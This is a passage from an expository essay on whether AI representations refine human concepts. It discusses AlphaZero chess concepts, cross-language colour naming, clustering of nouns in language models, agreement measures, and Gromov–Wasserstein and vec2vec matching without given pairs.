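Together they went from 13 correct answers in 52 to 24 in 51. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because those changes, which add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if it is calculated across the 13 concepts. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement.

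In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The two plans lead to positions that differ by a single pawn move. If the pawn has advanced, White can later sacrifice the queen and get the better position, but otherwise the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

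The grandmasters chose moves and did not sort positions, so this was not a refinement check. But the comparison could have failed, and the grandmasters showed no improvement on five of the concepts. Nobody could have improved the scores by matching AlphaZero's positions to different human ones. It is unclear what the grandmasters learned, because seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted them to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group taught with random positions would have helped to rule this out, but only the student programs had one. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, since according to the preprint they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

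Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the positions for one concept have in common. With only four test puzzles per concept, a grandmaster could find the right moves using a different idea that happens to agree with AlphaZero's on those four. More puzzles would make this less likely, and the rules of chess guarantee that more exist.

### Colour chips

No rulebook lists everything a colour word might depend on. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw their basic colour terms from a universal inventory of 11 categories. Their evidence came from 20 languages, 17 of which were written languages of industrialised societies. For most of the languages they tested only one speaker each, and these speakers lived near San Francisco and also spoke English.

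To improve on earlier work, fieldworkers for the World Color Survey asked about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest available saturation, and the other ten ran from black through grey to white. In an early summary in *Semantic Universals in Color Terminology*, Kay (1996) reported that the data broadly confirmed universal constraints on colour naming, although the sequence in which languages were supposed to acquire colour terms had to be loosened.

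Critics objected that researchers had judged by eye whether colour terms from different languages clustered together. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, measured the clustering instead. They used a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look, and represented each term by the average position of the chips that speakers gave that name. They then added up the distances from each term to the nearest term in each other language.

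To find out what chance would produce, Kay and Regier rotated each language's terms around the colour circle by a random angle. This kept the arrangement of terms within a language but scrambled the relation between languages. The real terms were closer together than in any of 1,000 scrambled versions. They were also closer than any scrambled version to the terms of Berlin and Kay's 20 languages, even when Kay and Regier left out the three unwritten languages of non-industrialised societies.

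They also counted how many individual speakers' averages fell on each chip. The 11 chips at the centres of the English terms had 153 each on average, compared with 61 for the other chips. The counts also peaked between English green and blue, probably because most of the surveyed languages use one term for both.

These tests could have failed, since the chart allows a language to put its terms anywhere. But they compare the centres of categories, and refinement depends on the boundaries. Suppose two languages each divide a row of chips into two terms, and one puts the boundary a single chip further along. The centres nearly coincide, but one term in each language straddles the other's boundary, so neither division refines the other. Kay and Regier mention a real case of conflicting boundaries, between English and Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. Berinmo speakers are better at telling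 remembered colours apart across a Berinmo boundary than across an English one, and English speakers show the reverse.

### What the colour chart leaves out

John Lucy, a critic of research into universals of colour naming, objected in 1997 that it "sets up a procedure which guarantees both their discovery and their form". He complained that the investigator decides which colour a category will count as. Kay and Regier's calculation largely answers this complaint, because it measures distances without asking anyone to label a term "red" or "blue". It does not address the concern that the chart of Munsell colour chips was built from hue, lightness and saturation.

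Saunders and van Brakel (1997), in *Are there nontrivial constraints on colour categorization?*, examined the assumptions that these three attributes describe colour completely and that colour is a universal domain of its own. They concluded that neither perception research nor neurophysiology places any non-trivial constraint on how people categorise colours.

The colour chips differ only in their place on the chart, so if a speaker names each chip consistently, the name is a function of hue, lightness and saturation. This holds whatever the word means, just as an AI's full state refines every human concept pulled back along a function. The survey could therefore show where on the chart people use a word, but not whether the word also depends on something the chart leaves out.

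Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines that the survey did not include, is the standard example. The anthropologist Harold Conklin described its colour terms, and Kay and Regier note that some researchers interpret terms like these as reflecting dryness and freshness. Suppose a speaker has one word for fresh plants, most of which are green, and another for dry plants, most of which are brown. Asked to name painted chips, the speaker might use the first word for green chips and the second for brown ones, and an investigator would then record terms for "green" and "brown". The investigator could discover the mistake by asking about a fresh brown shoot or a dry green leaf, but the chart contains neither. Similarly, no one could tell Christiano's two correspondences apart using camera images from a room without tampering.

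The chart can be used to detect some unfamiliar ways of sorting colours. *Colour categorization and the space between perception and language*, a commentary on Saunders and van Brakel, suggests that brightness may matter more than hue in some languages. The chips vary in lightness, so this pattern would show up in the names speakers give them. The commentary also suggests that some languages may not fit a model of hue, saturation and brightness at all, but the chips are much less suited to detecting that.

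Several replies defended the research. *Making light of keeping color categories in the dark* argues that Western influence can't explain the regularities, because the world's languages still have such varied systems of colour terms. It adds that researchers can study hue, brightness and saturation rigorously, and that giving up the standard models over a few anomalies would leave most of the variety unexplained. *Is there no cross-cultural evidence in colour categories of psychological laws* (1997) defends weaker constraints that make some categories more likely without ruling out exceptions. *Science ≠ Imperialism* (Kay and Berlin, 1997) also argues that the constraints are non-trivial.

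Kay and Regier's results support the defenders on how languages divide the chart, and a few exceptions do not undermine a statistical tendency. But the defence is much weaker against the Hanunóo example. Testing more languages on the same chips would not help, because the missing information is about objects that differ in freshness as well as colour.

### Human categories and clusters of nouns

Each colour chip is at least a particular object that everyone can look at. A noun already groups many objects together. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared human categories with those of language models over 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories. The items came from three psychological studies:

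| Study | Items | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rosch (1973) | 48 | 8 |
| Rosch (1975) | 552 | 10 |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) | 449 | 18 |

In these studies, the researchers supplied the categories, and people rated how good an example each item was of its category rather than sorting the items themselves. Rosch's list of birds includes "bat" as an untypical case, so if a model separates bats from birds, the comparison counts this as a disagreement with people, although most people would separate them too.

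Shani and colleagues examined more than 40 models, most of them with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They needed each model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5. For each item, they took the vector from the input layer, and also the vectors from the hidden layers when the item appeared in the sentence "This is a ...". They then used the k-means algorithm to divide the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, keeping each vector close to the centre of its cluster.

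Shani and colleagues mainly measured agreement by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input layers and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Older word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, did about as well as recent language models. The results changed little when they restarted the clustering from different random points.

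The average reported for the input layers is hard to reconcile with the study's appendix. In the appendix's table of scores for each model and dataset, no input-layer AMI is above 0.29, and most are below 0.1. The table omits Word2Vec and GloVe, but adding two sets of vectors could not raise the average to the reported figure. The agreement in the best layers is therefore better evidence than the input-layer average.

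The models agreed less with people about which items are typical. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality rating for each item with the similarity between the item's vector and the vector for the category's name. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, though it reached 0.44 for Word2Vec on two of the datasets.

Finally, they scored each grouping by adding two quantities: the information that a cluster carries about which item is in it, and the average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre. A lower total means a more compact grouping. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression while people preserve nuance. But k-means forms clusters so as to make the second quantity small. Human categories aren't formed that way, so they would probably have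 scored worse even if the model represented the nouns much as people do.

### Agreement scores and refinement

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) can't show whether a model's clusters refine the human categories. The clusters can refine the categories without the reverse being true, but swapping the two groupings leaves the AMI score unchanged.

Suppose people sort eight items into birds (robin, sparrow, gull, duck) and furniture (chair, stool, table, desk). An AI sorts them into four pairs: robin and sparrow, gull and duck, chair and stool, table and desk. The AI's pairs refine the human categories. If people and the AI swapped categories, the AI's would no longer refine the human ones, but AMI would be the same.

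In its usual form, AMI is

(I − E) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E).

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one grouping reveals about the other, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings. E is the mutual information expected by chance when the block sizes stay the same. For the four pairs, I is 1 bit, because knowing which pair an item is in is enough to tell whether it is a bird or furniture. The entropies are 1 and 2 bits. If the items are paired at random, three of an item's seven possible partners share its category, so a pair falls within one category with probability 3/7. Such a pair gives 1 bit about the category and a mixed pair gives 0, so E is 3/7 of a bit. AMI is therefore (1 − 3/7) / (1.5 − 3/7), or about 0.53, although the human categories can be recovered perfectly from the pairs.

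Conditional entropy tests refinement directly. If Q is the human grouping and P is the AI's, H(Q|P) is zero exactly when P refines Q, meaning that an item's AI block always determines its human category.

| AI's grouping of the eight items | Refines the human categories? | AMI | H(Q\|P) in bits | Average H(Q\|P) for random groupings with the same block sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs | yes | 0.53 | 0 | 0.57 |
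| Robin with sparrow, chair with stool, the rest alone | yes | 0.28 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Every item alone | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the birds with the chair, and the other furniture together | no | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The last grouping fails because someone who knows that an item is in the block of five can't be sure that it is a bird. Its AMI is still almost twice that of the second grouping, which passes. This is possible because an agreement score penalises an AI for distinctions that people do not make, while refinement allows any number of them.

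The penalty is reasonable because refinement cannot fail when every item has its own block, so a conditional entropy of zero is uninformative in that case. The last column addresses this without penalising useful distinctions. For the four pairs, random groupings leave an average of 0.57 bits of uncertainty, so a value of zero is informative. For single items, random groupings also leave zero bits. Conditional entropy is therefore most useful when reported next to its chance level.

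Shani and colleagues used as many clusters as human categories, so they could not have found refinement without finding identical groupings. If the clusters refined the categories, each category would contain at least one whole cluster. Because the numbers were equal, each would contain exactly one, which would have to fill it. A clustering that separated songbirds from seabirds would have to merge two other groups to stay within the limit, even if the model represented everything that people distinguish. An AMI of 0.55 therefore does not rule out recovering the human categories from a finer clustering. Shani and colleagues did vary the number of clusters when they measured compactness, and they could calculate the conditional entropy for the same clusters.

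### Distinctions within a noun

A better measure would not remove the limits of a list of nouns. The list can reveal some unfamiliar concepts. If a model grouped "robin" with "chair" and "gull" with "desk", researchers would notice that its clusters cut across the human categories. But the list can't reveal a concept that applies to some robins and not others, because it contains the word "robin" only once and the comparison assigns that word to a single cluster.

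Suppose an AI system that inspects used goods groups them by a pattern of wear that people have never noticed, which appears on some chairs, lamps and tables but not others. If the word list contains only "chair", "lamp" and "table", the system's clusters for these words could match the human categories perfectly, with an AMI of 1 and a conditional entropy of zero, and the result would not reveal the pattern of wear. Adding more nouns would not help. Phrases such as "scratched chair" divide the chairs further, but only by features that people already have words for.

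The same problem arises within human language when a word has several meanings. Shani and colleagues point out that a single vector for "bat" has to represent both the animal and the sports equipment, and that the sentence "This is a bat" does not make clear which is meant. They argue that such words are too rare in their list to explain the results, though the nouns have a median of two dictionary senses. They also repeated the study in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, using machine translations of the list. In those languages, larger models agreed better with the human categories, a trend that was absent in English. These comparisons also assume that each translated noun covers the same things as the original, which it may not.

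A list of chess terms would have had the same limits as the list of nouns. Grandmasters already know "bishop", "pawn" and "queen sacrifice", but AlphaZero's detour with the bishop depends on when to combine these ideas. Schut and colleagues could study the detour because two positions that differ by one pawn are separate items in their common set. Researchers looking for the pattern of wear would likewise need individual chairs and lamps, or photographs detailed enough to show the wear.

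## Matching colour judgements of people and language models without given pairs

In the studies of chess positions, colour chips and nouns, researchers knew in advance which items on the two sides corresponded. Some newer methods try to discover the pairs using only the similarities among the items on each side. They look for the pairing that best preserves these similarities. If this worked in general, nobody would have to supply a correspondence between a person's states and an AI system's. It works only if a single pairing preserves the similarities best and that pairing is correct.

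### Pairing items by their differences

Suppose a person rates how different three colours look, and someone measures how different three of an AI system's states are. The rows of this table do not correspond:

| Person's colours | Difference | AI's states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 1 | x, y | 3 |
| red, blue | 4 | x, z | 1 |
| orange, blue | 3 | y, z | 4 |

There are six one-to-one pairings. To score one, take each two colours in turn, subtract the difference between the states paired with them, and square the result. The score is the sum of the three squares, so lower is better:

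| Red | Orange | Blue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | x | y | 0 |
| x | z | y | 2 |
| y | x | z | 8 |
| x | y | z | 14 |
| y | z | x | 14 |
| z | y | x | 18 |

Only the first pairing preserves every difference. The second-best pairing swaps red and orange, which look alike, so small errors can make it score better than the first. If x and y differed by 3.6 and y and z by 3.4, the swapped pairing would score 0.32, which is better than the correct pairing's 0.72.

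Gromov–Wasserstein matching is a version of this calculation that also allows partial pairings. It looks for the weights Γ that minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between items i and j on one side, D′ₖₗ is the difference between items k and l on the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight that pairs i with k. The sum runs over all choices of i, j, k and l. The weights form a coupling, so each item's weights add up to its share of the total. The sum is the average squared discrepancy between Dᵢⱼ and D′ₖₗ when two pairs, (i, k) and (j, l), are drawn at random from the coupling.

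For 93 items there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, far too many to try. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a practical search. It starts with some coupling and scores how well each possible pair would fit with the way that coupling matches the other items. It then finds the coupling with the best total score, a much easier problem, and repeats both steps until the coupling settles. The result can depend on the starting point and is not guaranteed to be the best coupling overall.

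Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the method to translate words without a dictionary. Each language had its own set of word embeddings, vectors that place words with similar uses close together. The method compared the distances between English words with the distances between French words. Comparing the positions of an English word and a French word would be meaningless, because all the vectors of a language can be rotated without losing any information. The translations were about as good as those of the best dictionary-free methods then available.

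### When several pairings fit equally well

Suppose a person arranges four colours in a circle: red, yellow, green and blue. Neighbouring colours differ by 1 and opposite ones by 2. The AI's states w, x, y and z form a circle with the same distances. Red can be paired with any of the four states, and yellow with the next state in either direction, which determines the other two pairs. Eight of the 24 pairings therefore get the best possible score, zero, and which of them the search finds depends on where it starts.

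The result of the refinement check depends on which of these eight pairings is used. Suppose the human concept "warm" groups red with yellow and green with blue, and the AI's concept has the blocks {w, x} and {y, z}. The AI's concept refines "warm" under four of the pairings but not the other four. In two of those four refinements, {w, x} is paired with the warm colours, red and yellow, and in the other two it is paired with green and blue.

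A small irregularity in the differences between states can be enough to fix the meaning of "warm". If red and yellow differed by 1.5, and so did w and x, only two pairings would score zero. Both would match red and yellow with w and x, in one order or the other, so "warm" would carry over with a definite meaning even though nobody could say whether w or x was red. How precise a match has to be therefore depends on the concept.

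### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) applied the method to people and language models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. Their human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. Participants rated how different two colours were, from 0 to 7, for pairs drawn from 93 colours. The researchers averaged each group's ratings into a table of 4,278 differences.

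The language models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the main experiment, the researchers gave them each colour's hex code instead of showing them the colour. A hex code is a string of six characters that specifies amounts of red, green and blue light. Each model rated every pair five times on the same scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings. For comparison, they calculated the differences between the colours using two standard colour models, RGB and LAB.

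They ran the search 500 times for each comparison, from random starting points and with different settings, and kept the coupling with the lowest score. Only then did they use the identities of the colours, to count how many had received the highest weight with themselves. A random pairing would match one colour on average. These are the results for people with typical colour vision:

| Compared with | Correlation of differences when the pairs are given | Colours matched correctly without given pairs |
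|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 |

GPT-4's success rate of 91.4 per cent is remarkable for a model that received only colour codes. A version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour did slightly worse. The match between GPT-4 and the colour-blind group was correct for only one colour in 93, even though their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 when the pairs were given.

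LAB matched only four colours, although its correlation was almost as high as GPT-4's. The two results can differ because a correlation measures how well the right pairing fits, while matching succeeds only if the right pairing fits better than all the others. A failure can also mean that the search missed the best pairing. Comparing the scores of the right pairing and the one found would distinguish these explanations.

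GPT-3.5's mistakes mostly paired a colour with a similar one, so a broad concept such as "bluish" would still cover mostly the same colours after matching, but a concept that separates two close shades would not. The mistakes for LAB had no such pattern. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that neither language model was simply calculating distances in RGB or LAB. They leave open whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, because they compared its ratings, not its activations.

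### What people and models still shared

The search did not use the pairing, but the experiment still relied on a common set of colours. People and language models rated the same 93 colours, so a correct one-to-one pairing existed. The search would have produced a pairing even if each side had rated its own set of colours. As with the colour chart, the choice of colours also limited which differences could appear.

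Both sides also answered the same question on the same scale. This gives us a definite relation that we know on both sides, which Newman thought Russell lacked. Without it, even a perfect and unique match can be meaningless. For example, three towns on a straight road, with one kilometre between the first two and three between the last two, match red, orange and blue with a score of zero. We would not conclude from this that the first town is red, because we already know that one table contains distances and the other colour ratings.

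Kawakita and colleagues needed the true pairs to find out that the match with GPT-4 was right and the match with LAB was wrong. Among the 500 searches for GPT-4, those with lower scores tended to match more colours correctly, but the example of the towns shows that a low score is not enough to establish that a match is right.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the common list of items from training as well. They studied embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Different models produce incompatible vectors. Their program, vec2vec, learned to translate between two models' vectors using a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other.

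The program translates through an intermediate space that both models share. A second network classifies vectors as translated or genuine, and training rewards translations that it classifies as genuine. Training also rewards translations that return close to the original vector when translated back, and those that preserve the similarities between passages, as Gromov–Wasserstein matching does. In one test, dropping either of these last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

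To measure accuracy, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same passage. Some pairs of models were easy, because both models derived from BERT and their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation. Pairs from different families were a real test, since untranslated vectors matched no better than chance:

| Test, for models from different families | Correct matches |
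|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 82 to 100 per cent |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53 to 100 per cent |
| Medical records | 1 to 60 per cent |
| Text-only model to CLIP, which also learned from images | 0 to 35 per cent |
| CLIP to text-only model | 0 to 72 per cent |

For some pairs of models, the translations also preserved enough meaning for a program that reconstructs text from vectors to recover some information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of 50 emails. Existing matching methods, including Gromov–Wasserstein matching, scored close to zero on pairs of models from different families, even though the researchers gave them vectors for the same passages from both models. The success of Gromov–Wasserstein matching with 93 colours therefore doesn't show that it works for thousands of passages.

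Training was unreliable when the models were unrelated. Only 3 of 15 runs reached an accuracy of 80 per cent within the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Someone with no paired texts could not calculate accuracy and would need another way to recognise a successful run. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

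The two models in each comparison still had a good deal in common. Both sets of training passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so they covered the same topics in similar proportions. Accuracy fell on medical records, which contain many terms that are rare in that collection.

### Whether models converge on one representation

Jha and colleagues present their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. If so, methods that work without pairs have a common structure to find. The strong form adds that one can learn to translate between networks' representations without pairs, but it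 covers only networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many of these images and captions belonged together. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. This comparison relies on given pairs, since each image comes with its caption.

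In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with many more images. The overlap between one vision model and one language model was 13.5 per cent with 1,024 images, where chance would give about 1 per cent. With 15 million images, it fell to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35 to 62 per cent.

Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in agreement with the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest match for both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories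 but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Agreement also fell when images had several captions or captions had several images, because the test relies on one-to-one matches.

Another criticism is that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, even if their representations are unrelated, because they have more dimensions and more layers to choose from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs to see what scores chance would produce, and counted only similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They therefore propose that models converge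 on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extends this beyond close neighbours. It joins all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links and finds that capable models increasingly agree on the links. The trend fades as the comparison requires the lengths of the links to agree more closely.

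A recent reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), applies the idea of refinement to the measures of similarity. The distances between items determine the order of those distances, and this order determines both the neighbours and the network of links, but not the reverse. Two models can therefore have the same neighbours for every item but different distances. All these measures use a shared set of paired items, so ordering the measures by refinement does not help to find the pairs.

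Shi and colleagues also argue that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance could have removed the trend in overall similarity, so convergence on distances remains an open question. They attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer, which makes the test finer. Koepke and colleagues largely agree about the test, and treat agreement on fine detail as necessary for full convergence. On either account, the evidence for agreement between vision and language is stronger for broad categories than for fine distinctions. It is also stronger for neighbours than for distances, which Gromov–Wasserstein matching uses.

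### Distinctions that only one side makes

The successful matches all involve models trained on material that people produced. GPT-4 could have learned how people compare colours from what they have written about them. Kawakita and colleagues add that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that most of GPT-4's training text was presumably in English. The match is no less useful for finding human concepts in a model, but it is weak evidence about concepts that no one has expressed.

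The colour-blind group offers a more relevant comparison, because people with typical vision see distinctions that this group does not. Both groups rated the same colours and a correct pairing existed, yet the search found only 7 of the 93 pairs. This is a single comparison, and the GPT-3.5 and LAB results show that matching can fail for other reasons. Still, extra distinctions can be expected to make matching harder in general, because they change one side's table of differences, which is the only evidence the method uses. Like an agreement score, and unlike refinement, the method counts extra distinctions as errors.

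The method also matches states that have no real counterpart. Suppose the AI in the three-colour example had a fourth state, u, that corresponded to nothing the person could see. With equal shares, u would carry a quarter of the total weight, and a coupling has to assign all of it to red, orange or blue. The score might be worse, but u would still appear to have a human counterpart. One could let the method leave some weight unassigned for a penalty, but someone would have to choose the penalty.

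Supporters of convergence can reply that the world, not just human writing, gives models their common structure. The theorem about natural latents describes conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's, regardless of where the agents' data came from. Systems that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero, would provide a better test. If the similarities between chess positions in AlphaZero's representations could be matched with grandmasters' similarity judgements without given pairs, imitation would not explain the match.

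A correct match of this kind could help people learn a concept they lack. Once each AI state has a human counterpart, any grouping of the states corresponds to a grouping of colours that people can look at, even if they have no word for it. This works only if people can tell the relevant colours apart. If two AI states both correspond to what a person sees as the same shade of red, no grouping of that person's colours can match a concept that separates the two states.
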